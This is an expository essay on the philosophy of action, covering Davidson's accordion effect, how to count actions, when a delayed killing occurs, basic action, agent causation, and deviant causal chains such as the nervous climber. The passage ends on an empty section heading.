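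To find out which descriptions pass in the case of the switch, we can look for the man's reasons. He wanted to turn on the light and believed that flipping the switch would do it, so he flipped the switch intentionally. He also turned on the light intentionally, since that was what he wanted. Whether he illuminated the room intentionally depends on more than the case tells us. Most people who turn on a light want to see, but an electrician testing a bulb at noon may not care whether the room gets any brighter. "Alerting the burglar" fails, because he had no idea that there was a burglar. (Philosophers disagree about results that a person expects but does not want.)

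Alerting the burglar was still something he did. On Davidson's definition, an action has to be intentional under *some* description, and this one was intentional under the description "flipping the switch". Misreading a sign is also an action, because the person is intentionally reading the sign, even though nobody can misread one on purpose (people can only pretend to).

### The accordion

Joel Feinberg compared this feature of our language to an accordion. We can squeeze the description of what somebody did down to a movement of his body, or stretch it to include the consequences. The man's finger movement caused the switch to flip, the light to come on and the burglar to take fright, so we can say that he flipped the switch, turned on the light and frightened the burglar. Davidson pointed out that as long as the man meant to do something by moving his finger, we can attribute to him even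 results he did not foresee.

The accordion effect applies only if the agent meant to do something. Davidson imagined a naval officer who presses a button, thinking it will summon a steward with a cup of tea, and fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. The officer sank the ship, though he meant only to get tea. If a wave had thrown him against the button, the ship would still have sunk, but we would not count him as the agent. The effect also extends less easily through other people's actions. If Jones gets Smith to shoot Clifford, Jones has not shot Clifford, and it is unclear whether Jones has killed him, which matters for responsibility.

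Davidson thought that the accordion effect applied only to agents. If a batter hits a ball through a window, we say that the batter broke the window, but not that the bat did. This restriction seems too strict, since it is natural to say that a storm felled a tree, blocked a road and delayed a train. Davidson would call this shorthand for saying that one event caused others. But on his own account, "the man alerted the burglar" is also shorthand, for saying that something the man did caused the burglar to be alert. Davidson also conceded that the accordion effect doesn't help explain what makes the first movement an action.

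The word "by" links these descriptions in only one direction. The man alerted the burglar by turning on the light, and he turned on the light by flipping the switch, but he did not flip the switch by alerting the burglar. Identity, however, holds in both directions, so if Cicero is Tully, then Tully is Cicero. It therefore seems that flipping the switch and alerting the burglar can't be the same thing.

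Hornsby can accept this and still count one action. She distinguishes a person's action, which is a particular event, from the things the person does. If Mary flips a switch and turns on a light, she has done two things, and plenty of people have done one without the other, for instance by flipping a switch during a power cut. But Mary's doing them was a single event. If "by" relates the things she did, the relation can hold in only one direction without there being two actions.

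### Counting

Davidson's main argument for counting one action concerns a queen who moves her hand and so pours poison into a king's ear. If moving her hand and killing the king were two actions, we would have to explain how they were related. The first can't have caused the second, because then she would have caused herself to kill the king, and it is hard to see what more she had to do. Moving her hand was already enough to cause his death, and doing something that causes a death is killing. Davidson thought that philosophers who count two actions confuse a description with what it describes. Saying "she killed the king" instead of "she moved her hand" adds a later event, the king's death, to the description without making the action any longer.

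On this account the man's turning on the light is still a different event from the light's going on, which it causes. (Ruben's one-particularism, by contrast, makes them a single event.)

Alvin Goldman counted differently, because he held that actions are distinct whenever the properties they involve are distinct. Flipping a switch is one property and turning on a light is another, so the man performed two actions, and the flipping *generated* the turning on. One action can generate another by causing something, as here, or by convention, as when a driver signals by putting his arm out of the window. Philosophers call Goldman's way of counting fine-grained and Davidson's coarse-grained.

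The best evidence for the fine-grained view comes from what actions cause. Suppose Ned's playing the piano put Dolly to sleep and woke Molly. It sounds wrong to say that his putting Dolly to sleep woke Molly. If that claim is false, then playing the piano and putting Dolly to sleep had different effects and must have been different events.

Someone who counts one action can answer that the odd sentence is true but misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to saying that a man married his widow, which is true even though she was not a widow at the time. "Putting Dolly to sleep" identifies what Ned did by an effect that has nothing to do with Molly. The oddness disappears if we say instead that what Ned did to put Dolly to sleep also woke Molly.

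Goldman's method also multiplies actions quickly. Pumping water, pumping water at noon and pumping water while smiling are three different properties, so a man who smiles as he pumps water at noon performs three pumpings. Anscombe said that this was like taking the author of *David Copperfield* and the author of *Bleak House* for two different men. If a man pumped water only once, and did it at noon, it seems trivial to infer that his pumping was his pumping at noon, but on Goldman's fine-grained view they are different actions. According to the Encyclopedia, his defenders probably can't do more than accept such results. They could add that we ordinarily count whole chains of generated actions, and that the man at the switch set off only one.

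*Actions and Events* proposes a compromise. When one act generates another in Goldman's sense, there are two actions if the generation is causal and one if it is of any other kind. On this view, the man who flipped the switch and turned on the light performed two actions, but the driver who put out his arm and signalled performed only one. The compromise removes the extra pumpings but does not answer the argument about the queen, who had nothing left to do after moving her hand.

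### Shot on Monday, dead on Wednesday

The coarse-grained view faces a problem when an action's result is delayed. Suppose a man shoots somebody in a car park on Monday, and the victim dies of the wound in hospital on Wednesday. The man killed him by shooting him, but when and where did he kill him? Judith Jarvis Thomson made this problem famous in 1971. The delay can last decades. A gunman wounded James Brady, the White House press secretary, during an attempt on President Reagan's life in 1981. Brady died of the wound in 2014, and a medical examiner ruled his death a homicide.

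If the shooting was the killing, then the killing took place on Monday in the car park. It seems to follow that by Tuesday the man had killed somebody who was still alive. Davidson at first accepted this. In his example, a man on Earth poisons a spaceship's water tank, and the traveller drinks from it on reaching Mars. Davidson held that the poisoner has killed the traveller long before the traveller dies. He thought this sounds wrong partly because we can seldom tell that an action is a killing until somebody is dead, and he noted that it sounds less wrong when death is certain. But even if a patient is certain to die on Wednesday, it is very hard to hear "he has killed him" as literally true on Tuesday, while the patient is still alive.

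Bennett (1973), in *Shooting, Killing, and Dying*, tried to keep the single action without this consequence. He held that the man's action on Monday was a shooting and that it *became* a killing on Wednesday, when the victim died. So on Tuesday the man had not yet killed anyone, though nothing remained for him to do. An action can acquire a characteristic after it is over, just as a person can become notorious after death. The woman who gave birth to Richard Wagner in 1813 did not count as having given birth to the composer of *Parsifal* until he composed it decades later. Bennett also appealed to the law, since prosecutors may charge the man with assault on Monday and change the charge to homicide when the victim dies.

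Critics say this only postpones the problem. By Thursday, Monday's shooting *is* a killing, so it seems true on Thursday that the man killed his victim on Monday, two days before the victim died. Bennett answers that "on Monday" can correctly tell someone when the action took place, but misleads anyone who takes it as the date of the death.

Davidson reached a similar position in 1985 through grammar. He now thought that "he killed him" reports two events, the man's action and the death it caused. On this view, a full answer to "When did he kill him?" gives both dates, although the action itself took place on Monday.

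Davidson applied this to a criminal appeal. Two men, Thomas and Humphries, fought aboard an Irish ship about fifteen miles off the Welsh coast, and Humphries went overboard and died. Thomas's lawyer argued that the Irish court could not try him for manslaughter because the death had not occurred on the ship. The court rejected the argument. Davidson agreed with the result because the death, though required for manslaughter, was not part of what Thomas did.

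Thomas's lawyer in effect took the view that a killing is a larger event that includes the death, a view philosophers usually associate with Thomson. The killing lasts from Monday to Wednesday and spans both the car park and the hospital, so nobody is killed before he dies. The difficulty is that if the gunman himself dies on Tuesday morning, his action goes on for another day without him, and in Brady's case the killing would have lasted thirty-three years.

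Defenders of long actions point out that a man in an armchair can truthfully say that he is baking bread while the loaf is in the oven. But he can still take the loaf out, and if he dropped dead we would stop saying that he was baking bread. Being able to intervene isn't enough to make an action continue, though. A gunman might stand over his dying victim for two days, able to call an ambulance at any time, and we still wouldn't say that he was killing him throughout those two days.

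Philosophers who count the shooting and the killing as two actions can give them different dates. In *Action and Its Explanation* (2003), Ruben put the killing when and where the victim dies. That is on Wednesday, in a hospital the gunman may never have entered, and it holds even if the gunman is already dead. Ruben compared this to Adam and Eve gaining another descendant whenever a child is born. Philosophers call this a Cambridge change, in which something new becomes true of a thing without the thing itself changing, and Ruben called the killing a Cambridge action. Marras, in a review of the book, finds the idea unsettling. Adam and Eve had no say in the births of their remote descendants, but the gunman's killing was as real an action as his pulling the trigger. Marras doubts that we could hold him accountable for the killing unless the wounding was the killing or became it.

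These proposals all treat the killing as an event, and *Events, Processes, and the Time of a Killing* (2020) traces the puzzle to that assumption. On its account, the killing is a process that starts with the man's action and continues in the victim's body after the action is over. On Monday the man *was killing* his victim but had not yet killed him, just as a cook is baking a cake before the cake is baked. Bennett would disagree, since he thought it false to say "he is killing him" during the shooting if the victim then lives for hours. On the process account, we are reluctant to say this because killings are usually quick. A further difficulty is that a cook can have been baking a cake that never gets baked, so the account apparently implies that the gunman was killing his victim even if a surgeon saves the victim and he recovers.

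The question may require more precision than the word "kill" allows. *When Did the Killing Occur?* argues that we can locate killings in time and space, but less exactly than shootings. Nobody objects to saying that the man killed his victim that week. Everyone in the dispute agrees about what happened on each of the three days, and they disagree mainly about how to apply the verb "kill" to it. The case is therefore a weak reason to give up the view that the shooting and the killing are a single action, particularly since Davidson's later analysis lets us state both dates without absurdity.

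### Where doing starts

The man turned on the light by flipping the switch, and flipped the switch by moving his finger. If he could move his finger only by doing something else, and could do that only by doing another thing, and so on without end, it seems he could never have started. Danto and many others concluded that every such series must end in a basic action, which the person does without doing it by means of another action.

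Which actions are basic can vary with the occasion. Raising an arm usually is, but *Action and Aberration* describes a woman who raises her left arm by lifting it with her right. It can also vary with the sense of "by". In the Encyclopedia's example, a baseball pitcher moves her arm as a means to pitching, so pitching isn't basic in that sense. Yet she may be unable to make just those movements unless she is actually pitching, so she may not know how to pitch by doing anything simpler.

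Davidson held that basic actions are bodily movements, though he used "movement" broadly enough to include standing still and even deciding. He thought the longer descriptions add no further actions, so he concluded that "we never do more than move our bodies" and that nature does the rest. People still build dams on this view, but their building consists of bodily movements that we describe by what they bring about. The quoted sentence can seem to deny this, and in a 1979 note Davidson called it misleading when taken out of context.

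Someone could object that most people can't make the finger movements for tying a shoelace unless they have a lace in their hands, and couldn't say what those movements are. Davidson replied that they can always describe themselves as moving their fingers in just the way needed to tie the lace. He admitted that such descriptions are trivial, but he needed only to show that the person knows the movement under some description.

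Michael Thompson doubts that there are any basic actions. Suppose a woman intentionally pushes a stone across a yard. In doing so, she intentionally pushes it halfway, and before that a quarter of the way, and so on without end. She seems to make each push by making a shorter one, so none is basic. Moving a finger also takes time, so the argument applies there too.

The argument is less convincing for very short pushes. If the yard is ten metres across, twenty halvings leave about a hundredth of a millimetre. It is doubtful that she intentionally pushes the stone that far, since she couldn't stop it there if she tried. It is also unclear whether she crosses the yard *by* pushing the stone that first tiny distance, since that push may be only part of the crossing and not a means to it.

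Douglas Lavin, in *Must There Be Basic Action?* (2012), complains that philosophers take the idea of basic action for granted as common sense. His own challenge, as the Encyclopedia reports it, supposes that a man's moving his finger is a basic action, one he does not do by doing anything else. The movement has stages, and since he does not do these, they must merely happen. He is then roughly a bystander to the progress of his own action. Lavin allows that this may sometimes be so, but finds it alarming that it would be so whenever anyone acts. He compares this condition to that of workers alienated from their labour in Marx's account.

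One response appeals to skill. Will Small, whose *Basic Action and Practical Knowledge* examines the idea that basic actions are exercises of skill, suggests that our agency rests on practical skills that order means and ends without our having to think about it. A woman signing her name does not plan each loop of the pen, but the loops don't merely happen to her. This seems true to experience, and it weakens Lavin's assumption that whatever a person does not do as a separate step must merely happen.

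The reply is less helpful to the causal theory of action, Lavin's main target. That theory explains an intentional action as a bodily movement with the right mental cause, so it needs a movement that we can first describe as a mere event. Its defenders look for one in basic action. But if the loops of a signature are already the woman's doing, and not just hand movements that her intention sets off, the defenders still have to say what the mere event was.

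## Jane melts the chocolate, and whether acting is causing

Jane lights the gas under a pan and melts a bar of chocolate. If she melted the chocolate, then the chocolate melted. The reverse doesn't follow, since chocolate also melts in the sun. "Melt" is transitive in "Jane melted the chocolate" and intransitive in "the chocolate melted". Many English verbs allow the same inference, and some philosophers call them ergative verbs. If Rupert woke Rachel, for example, then Rachel woke. "Raise" and "rise" are related in the same way, but English has a separate word for each sense. So Wittgenstein's question about the arm is part of the more general question of how Jane's melting the chocolate is related to the chocolate's melting.

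The two senses are easy to confuse when a verb becomes a noun. "A movement of Jane's finger" can mean her moving the finger or the finger's moving. Alvarez and Hyman (1998), in *Agents and their Actions*, show how this ambiguity can lead to a bad argument. When Jane moves her finger, she causes a movement of her finger, and her action is a movement of her finger, so it seems that she causes her action. But she causes the finger's moving, while her action is her moving it.

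### An event inside Jane

Hornsby's *Actions* placed what Jane does inside her body. Steward (2014), in *Causing Things and Doing Things*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. Jane moves her hand only if she causes her hand to move.
2. So her moving her hand is an event that causes her hand to move.
3. Whatever events cause her hand to move presumably occur inside her body.
4. So her moving her hand occurs inside her body.

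Hornsby calls this inner event a trying. She counts Jane's moving her hand and her melting the chocolate as one action, so Jane's action of melting the chocolate also takes place inside her, and may be over before the chocolate begins to soften.

One problem with this is that we can watch Jane melt the chocolate, but we can't watch events in her nervous system. Hornsby suggested that we might see an action by seeing either its effects or the person at the time. Alvarez and Hyman reply that we don't see a door inside a house open just by looking at the house, or see an engine's pistons move by seeing the car speed up. Hornsby later withdrew the claim that actions occur inside the body.

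Steward doubts that the argument reaches its third step. Jane's moving her hand is her causing it to move, but it is a further claim that this causing is an event which itself causes the movement. If we accept that claim, we lose our reason for thinking that every event that causes the hand to move is inside the body. Steward gives the example of a printer. Parts moving inside it help cause the page to come out, but the whole printer prints the page, and anyone looking in its direction can see it doing so. Asked where the printing took place, she would say only that it was where the printer was.

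Paul Pietroski also thinks that an action is a trying that causes a bodily movement. But in *Actions, Adjuncts, and Agency* (1998), he proposes that words like "shooting" cover more than the action. When Booth shot Lincoln by pulling a trigger, there is good reason to count one action. Yet Booth shot Lincoln with a pistol but did not pull the trigger with a pistol. If each phrase states a condition on an event, as in Davidson's analysis of the buttered toast, the shooting and the pulling must be different events. Pietroski's solution is that both are complex events that include Booth's action and some of its effects. Jane's melting the chocolate would likewise include her action and what happens in the pan.

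Alvarez and Hyman object that theories of this kind make what we do partly invisible. This objection is mild, since we see most things by seeing parts of them. *Acting and causing*, a review of Pietroski's later book *Causing Actions*, makes a better objection. Pietroski denies that tryings are inner in the way that brain events are, and according to the review, this leaves him no theoretical reason to deny that they are usually "out there".

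### Causing without an event

Davidson would say that Jane's melting the chocolate is the movement of her hand that lit the gas, and that the chocolate's melting is a later event that it caused. But he held that when raising an arm is a basic action, the raising and the rising are the same event. Alvarez and Hyman object that to raise an arm is to cause it to rise, and that causing something can't be the same as the thing caused, just as making a pot isn't the same as the pot. Davidson could reply that there is no separate causing here. In his view, the agent's reasons cause the arm to rise, and that is why its rising counts as the agent's raising it.

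Alvarez and Hyman argue that Jane's action is her causing the chocolate to melt, and that this causing is not an event. They reason that if her moving her hand were an event, it would be either the hand's motion or a cause of that motion. It can't be the motion, because causing an event is different from the event caused, and it can't be a cause of the motion, because then we could not see it. This leaves out a third option, a longer event that includes both the motion and its cause. Alvarez and Hyman mention theories of this kind but set them aside, so their conclusion is less secure than it looks.

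On their account, an action has a *result* and may have *consequences*. The result of Jane's melting the chocolate is the chocolate's melting, because she can't melt it unless it melts. If the chocolate drips on the tablecloth, the stain is a consequence. They count actions by results, so Jane performed two actions when she lit the gas and melted the chocolate. They agree with Davidson that his queen had nothing left to do once she had moved her hand, but they don't think this shows that she performed only one action. When a white billiard ball strikes a red one, nothing more has to happen for the red ball to start moving, yet there are still two events.

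Results may not be enough to tell actions apart. Bianchi (2024), in *Causers, Causes, and Doers*, imagines a ball that follows the same path at the same times whether somebody kicks it or throws it. Kicking and throwing are different actions, so Bianchi adds that two actions are the same only if the agent also brought about the result in the same way.

If acting is causing, every action must cause something. Carl Ginet thought that some mental actions were exceptions. He could find no event that someone causes by silently saying the French word *peu* to herself. Steward suggests that the speaker causes the familiar experience of almost hearing the word. A harder case is a patient who, after a spinal anaesthetic, tries to raise her leg and can't. Steward thinks that the patient does act, and that she probably causes some change in her nervous system. But we know this from physiology and from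 what trying feels like, not from the concept of action alone.

### In the pan

In 2003 Ruben held that an action is never identical with the event it necessarily involves. Marras reports two of his reasons. When someone kills a queen, her death happens only to her, but the killing also involves the killer. The killing may also be culpable, while the death is not.

Ruben later changed his mind and now holds that Jane's melting the chocolate *is* the chocolate's melting, a view he calls one-particularism. On this view, there is a single event, which we can describe with or without mentioning Jane. He compares this to calling a red surface "coloured", which refers to the surface's red colour without specifying that it is red.

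Ruben reached this view by asking where actions take place. He counts melting the chocolate and moving a hand as two actions, and he sees no reason why the melting should take place where the hand moves. He thinks it is more natural to say that a person's opening a door occurs where and when the door opens. He also treats the person's opening the door and the door's opening as a single event, because he finds it extravagant to suppose there are two when one would do. It follows that many actions take place far from the agent's body, sometimes long after the body has stopped moving.

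Alvarez and Hyman mention a case from a 1997 letter to *The Economist*, in which a programmer in Bangalore repairs software on a computer in London over a satellite link. Suppose she does it by restarting the computer. On Hornsby's 1980 view, her restarting the computer takes place inside her body, and on Davidson's it takes place at her keyboard. Steward would say it takes place wherever she is. Ruben would say it takes place in London, because the computer restarts there.

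Alvarez and Hyman think that a direct answer would have to be vague enough to cover both cities, but that we can always answer indirectly by saying that she typed the command in Bangalore and the computer restarted in London. The letter was about tax, and a tax authority may need to choose one city. But we already know from the indirect answer where everything happened, so there is probably no further fact about the programmer's location or the computer's for philosophers to discover.

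### A businesswoman and a gunsmith

The comparison with the pot is a problem for Ruben too. If Jane's melting the chocolate is her causing it to melt, it can't be the melting she causes. Ruben answers that there are no causings. He accepts that Jane caused the chocolate to melt, but denies that this requires an additional event, her causing of it. He calls causings "clutter", as he does tryings.

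*Nominalization and Agent Causation* makes a similar point. If a spark caused a fire, there were two events, the spark and the fire. It is doubtful that the phrase "the spark's causing the fire" names a third. If it did, we could ask what caused that event. According to Marras, Ruben was already asking in 2003 whether causings can be caused.

This argument does little to undermine Alvarez and Hyman's view, since they agree that causings are not events. But Ruben also argues that people can cause a result without performing the corresponding action. Bianchi explains this argument with the case of a businesswoman who hires a hitman to kill her rival. She causes the rival's death, but the hitman does the killing. In a similar story by Jerrold Katz, a gunsmith repairs a sheriff's gun badly, the gun jams in a gunfight, and the sheriff dies. The gunsmith causes the death but does not kill the sheriff.

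What we pick out as *the* cause of a death depends partly on our interests. An inquiry into faulty repairs might well pick out the gunsmith rather than the killer. But it would be absurd if who killed the sheriff depended on who was asking, so we can't distinguish the killer from the gunsmith by saying that the killer is *the* cause and the gunsmith is only one cause among many.

Bianchi defends the view that acting is causing by distinguishing causes from causers. Almost anything in the history of an event can be one of its causes, but a causer is a thing or person that produces the event by exercising a power. If Eric cooks a meal and Jane eats it, Eric may be among the causes of her being fed, but he did not eat the meal, because he did none of the chewing or swallowing. Bianchi therefore requires an agent to bring about the result in a way specific enough to count as eating, or as killing.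 This deals with the counterexamples but makes the view less informative, because we must know what counts as killing before we can say which ways of causing a death are killings. Bianchi accepts that the account is not an analysis.

### Pushing a cart

In her review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Steward calls one-particularism "deeply implausible". Melting, in the intransitive sense, is something the chocolate did. Jane didn't melt, and if she had, that would have been something that happened to her, not an action. Steward allows that a phrase can refer to an action without mentioning the agent, as "the most hideous action ever undertaken" does, but she thinks a phrase like "the chocolate's melting" could refer to Jane's action only if melting, in that sense, were something Jane did.

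This argument relies heavily on grammar. If actions are events, "the event that ruined the tablecloth" might refer to Jane's action, even though the phrase doesn't name anything that people do. Ruben could say that "the chocolate's melting" is another indirect way of referring to her action.

Steward also suspects that one-particularism is only a thesis about words. Ruben insists that he is writing about actions themselves, not sentences or concepts, but the clearest version of the view Steward can find is about pairs of phrases formed from ergative verbs. On this version, "Jane's melting the chocolate" and "the chocolate's melting" refer to the same event, and the same goes for pairs formed from "open", "wake" and other ergative verbs.

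"Push" does not fit this pattern. If Jane pushes a cart, it doesn't follow that the cart pushes. Ruben thinks this supports his view, because there is no event of the cart's being pushed that her pushing could cause, and so no reason to count two events. Steward replies in a review that the verb just doesn't specify what Jane causes. She may still cause the wheels to turn and the cart to move, and her pushing may consist in causing things of this kind. Even if the cart is stuck, she causes her muscles and tendons to move.

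Ruben seems to gain little from the example. If Jane moves the cart by pushing it, then on his view her moving the cart is the cart's moving. But this leaves open which event her *pushing* is. It can't be the cart's moving, since she can push a cart that doesn't move.

He could avoid mentioning verbs by saying that an action is identical with whatever event must occur for it to be an action of its kind. A killing would then be a death, even though "kill" and "die" are different words. This thesis is clearly about more than language, but it raises again his earlier question of how a culpable killing can be the same event as a death that is not culpable.

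### Magnets, acid and people

"Jane caused the chocolate to melt" seems to name a person as the cause. For Davidson this is shorthand, and the real cause is an event, such as the movement of her hand. Philosophers who believe in agent causation take such sentences literally. They hold that people cause things to happen, and that we can't reduce this to events causing other events.

Roderick Chisholm held that when a man does something, he himself makes an event happen in his brain, and this event then causes the rest. He thought people differed in this from inanimate objects, among which only events cause events. He and Richard Taylor also held that agents cause their own actions. Alvarez and Hyman argue that this last claim leads to a regress. If an action is an event that its agent causes, we can ask whether her causing it is also an action. If it is, she must have caused that as well,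 and so on without end. If it isn't, we need a principle for deciding which causings are actions, and they can find none that works.

They avoid the regress by saying that agents cause the results of their actions but not the actions themselves. Ruben can't say this, because on his view the result *is* the action, so Jane causes her action when she causes the chocolate to melt. But Ruben thinks he avoids the regress by denying that there are causings. If there is no such thing as Jane's causing her action, then it can't be a further action.

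More recent defenders of agent causation try to make it less mysterious by finding it throughout nature. Alvarez and Hyman say that a volume of acid dissolves a lump of zinc just as genuinely as a man drops the zinc into it. Both exercise their powers, though only the man can choose whether to do so. Erasmus Mayr's *Understanding Human Agency* makes a similar comparison with a magnet, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The magnet exercises its power simply by attracting a metal ball, without first doing something else that sets the ball moving. In the same way, a person who moves her arm exercises a power to move it, without first doing something else that makes it move. The reviewer is not fully persuaded, because exercising a power seems to be an event, and Mayr denies that any such event produces the movement.

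Another objection is that causes are supposed to fall under general laws, and there is no law that people like Jane always produce melted chocolate. Steward replies that laws matter when we want to know which factors make a difference, as when scientists look for the causes of cancer. But someone who hears a knock at the door at night wants to know who is there, and it wouldn't help to tell her that blows on wood always make a sound. General facts still limit the possible answers, since a spider couldn't have knocked. But a person can cause a result even if she produces that kind of result only once in her life.

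### Why at noon?

C. D. Broad raised a famous objection to agent causation in 1952. Suppose that Jane raises her arm at noon. She was there all morning and will be there all afternoon. If the cause of her arm's rising was simply Jane, nothing about her seems to explain why it rose at noon and not at ten past. Broad concluded that when something causes an event to happen at a particular time, the event's causes must include other events, because only events have dates.

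One reply starts from the view in *Thing causation* (Baron-Schmitt 2024) that causes are fundamentally things, not events. On this view, a thing causes another thing to do something *by* doing something itself. A bomb makes a building collapse by exploding. The bomb may have been there for weeks, but it exploded at noon, which explains why the building collapsed when it did. Similarly, Jane melted the chocolate by lighting the gas at a certain time.

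Baron-Schmitt denies that this is really event causation. If he waves both hands at once and so causes something, he causes it by waving, but it doesn't follow that either wave is the cause. The reply is less straightforward when Jane raises her arm, because raising an arm is normally a basic action. Baron-Schmitt thinks that things only ever cause something by doing something further, so he has to show that his view doesn't lead to a regress of its own.

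Alvarez and Hyman can more easily give Broad the events he asked for while still holding that Jane was a cause. They think that both Jane and events in her nervous system caused her arm to rise, and that the two explanations complement each other, just as a chemist's account of what happens in the acid helps to explain how the acid dissolves the zinc. The events in her nervous system happen at particular times, so they can explain why her arm rose when it did.

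Chisholm can't give this answer if he holds that, when people act freely, no earlier event causes the first event in the brain. But he could question whether there must be an explanation of why Jane raised her arm at noon *rather than* at ten past. *Is Agent Causation Possible?* rejects the objection because it demands explanations of this kind for free actions, though the paper argues that a slightly different objection succeeds. The demand does seem too strong. Jane may have spent all morning wanting to stretch, which would explain why she raised her arm but not why she did it at noon.

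## A climber who loosens his hold, and the causes that make an action

Jane's wish to stretch explains why she raised her arm only if she raised it *because* of that wish. Davidson held that this "because" is causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his argument with Larry, who wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda and believes he can get either from Gus the barber. He goes to Gus only for the haircut.

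Both desires count in favour of the trip, and in 1963 the only difference Davidson could find in such cases was that one desire caused the action and the other did not. Kietzmann (2022) calls this Davidson's "master argument". Anyone who denies that reasons are causes must say what else distinguishes the reason Larry acted on from the one he merely had. Philosophers call this problem Davidson's challenge.

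Larry could be wrong about his real reason. Davidson imagined a man who poisons Charles. The man wants to spare Charles pain and also wants him out of the way, and he may be wrong about which motive made him do it. If he can be wrong, his real reason must depend on something other than his opinion. Still, Davidson's argument only shows that causation would explain the difference, and that he knew of nothing else that would. A good enough rival explanation would weaken it.

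### Sunburn and a hurricane

According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many of Davidson's contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not cause anything. They thought "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" explains the kneeling without citing the decision as its cause.

Melden, from whom Davidson took the example of the driver who signals a turn, argued that the driver's wanting to signal can't cause his action. Hume had taught that a cause and its effect are logically independent, so we can learn what causes what only from experience. But a driver doesn't count as intentionally signalling a turn unless he wants or intends to signal, so his wanting to signal is logically tied to the action.

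Davidson replied that logical ties hold between descriptions, whereas causes and effects are events. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, yet the sun does cause sunburn. We can describe any effect in a way that ties it logically to its cause. If A caused B, then "the cause of B caused B" is true by logic alone, but A still caused B.

Davidson gave a similar answer to philosophers who argued, as critics of agent causation do, from the lack of general laws. He agreed that there is no strict law that people who want haircuts go to barbers, and he thought that no amount of refinement would produce one. But a law can cover the same events under a different description. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, it would be silly to look for a law about events reported on page 5. Similarly, the law that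 covers Larry's trip might belong to neurology or physics.

In *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, Löhrer (2016) argues that this reply leaves Davidson unable to meet his own challenge. If the reply is right, we know that Larry's trip had a physical cause, but not whether that cause was his wanting a haircut or his wanting cream soda. Davidson could answer that he was explaining what makes one explanation true, not how to discover which one is true.

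An example from Fred Dretske, discussed in an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, is harder to answer. A soprano's singing shatters a glass because of its sound, regardless of what the words mean. If the laws behind Larry's trip involve only physical properties of his brain, then the content of his desire, a haircut, may be as irrelevant as the meaning of the soprano's words. Yet surely he went to a barber because he wanted a haircut. The article adds that nobody has a very good theory of how the content of a desire helps to cause behaviour, so this is a gap in the causal theory but not yet a refutation.

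### Wild pigs

Even if reasons cause actions, an action cannot be defined as a bodily movement caused by a desire and a belief that make sense of it. Davidson himself gave a counterexample in 1973. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This desire and belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens. They make sense of letting go, and they cause his hand to open, but he does not choose to let go and does not do it intentionally.

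Adding a further step does not help. We could require that the climber's desire and belief cause him to *want* to loosen his hold, and that this new desire cause the loosening. But the new desire might unnerve him just as the old one did.

Davidson took a second example from Daniel Bennett. A gunman tries to kill someone and misses badly, but the noise of the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The gunman wanted the man dead, fired for that reason, and caused his death by firing, but it seems wrong to say that he killed him intentionally.

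In both stories the right mental states cause the right result in the wrong way, which philosophers call a deviant causal chain. The climber's case is an example of *primary* deviance, because the loosening of his hand isn't an action. The gunman's case is an example of *secondary* deviance, because he acts when he intentionally pulls the trigger, but he doesn't intentionally cause the death that follows. The climber's case is the more serious problem for anyone who wants to define action.

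Davidson held that attitudes must cause an action "in the right way" to be the reasons for it, but he said he despaired of spelling out what that way is. He still believed that reasons are causes. The climber example is consistent with this view, because causation by the attitudes can be necessary for acting on them without being sufficient. Other causal theorists have tried to define the right way.

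### Following the plan

The gunman planned to kill his victim with a bullet, and the pigs were not part of that plan. An obvious remedy, which the Encyclopedia credits to Alfred Mele and Paul Moser, is to require that events roughly follow the agent's plan. "Roughly" is needed because a gunman who aims at the heart and hits the head has still killed intentionally. If the bullet ricochets off a wall into the victim, people may disagree about whether the killing was intentional, but the word "intentional" may be vague here.

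But following the plan can't be enough. The older article describes Reggie, who wrongly believes he can control which lottery ticket will win. He enters the lottery intending to win, and everything goes according to his plan. Yet he didn't win intentionally, because his win didn't result from any skill. So a definition would also have to require that the agent succeed through ability.

A plan also does little to solve the climber's problem. Davidson's climber hasn't formed a plan to let go, but in a similar case, a waiter plans to startle his boss by knocking over a stack of glasses. The thought of his boss's reaction unsettles him so badly that he staggers into the stack and knocks it over. The glasses fall as he intended, but he did not knock them over intentionally.

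### Nothing in between

In both the waiter's case and the climber's, a fit of nerves comes between the mental state and the movement. Mele suggests that the intention must be the *proximate* cause of the action, with nothing intervening, which rules out both cases. But this can't be a condition on killing, because even in an ordinary shooting a trigger, a cartridge and a bullet in flight come between the intention and the death. In the gunman's case, the condition could apply only to his pulling the trigger, which was intentional anyway.

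Sehon objects that even ordinary bodily movements would fail this test. When a person raises her arm, her muscles contract first. On Davidson's account, contracting them is an action because it is intentional under the description "doing something that causes the arm to move". So another action comes between her intention and the rising of her arm. Mele's defenders could say, as Hornsby once did, that raising an arm begins inside the body, before the muscles contract. But then Mele's proposal would depend on one of the most disputed claims about where actions take place.

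Mele has also imagined "Promethean agents", whose brains contain a mechanism that lets commands reach the muscles if they come directly from an intention but blocks those that come from a nervous state. Nerves could never open a Promethean climber's hand. Löhrer objects that this excludes too much, because a competitor may need the excitement of the occasion to do her best, and she still acts intentionally. The objection is good if the mechanism blocks every command that excitement has influenced. But excitement can help a runner to sprint without taking control of her legs, whereas nerves took control of the climber's hand. A causal theorist needs to explain that difference.

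### A stickier rope

Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop appeal to how behaviour responds to circumstances. If the rope had been sticky, a climber letting go on purpose would have opened his fingers further or shaken the rope off. If he had noticed that a safety latch fastened the rope to his hips, he would have realised that letting go was useless and tried something else. As the Encyclopedia points out, the unnerved climber's hand would have done the same thing whatever the rope was like.

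This idea also helps with the gunman. If his victim had been standing further to the left, he would have aimed further to the left, and in a normal shooting the bullet would have gone there. The pigs, however, would have run wherever the noise drove them. So although nobody can steer a bullet after firing it, a death in a normal shooting depends on the gunman's aim in a way that this death did not.

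Sensitivity is probably not sufficient. Suppose that another person could read the climber's intentions and move his fingers by remote control, making every adjustment the climber would have made. The hand would then be sensitive to what the climber intended, but it is doubtful that *he* would be letting go. The reason can't just be that the route runs outside his body, since a paralysed man who speaks through an implant and a computer surely does speak. The difference seems to be that the other person could decide at any moment not to cooperate. If so, the causal theorist needs to add a condition about other people's decisions.

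### Coasting downhill

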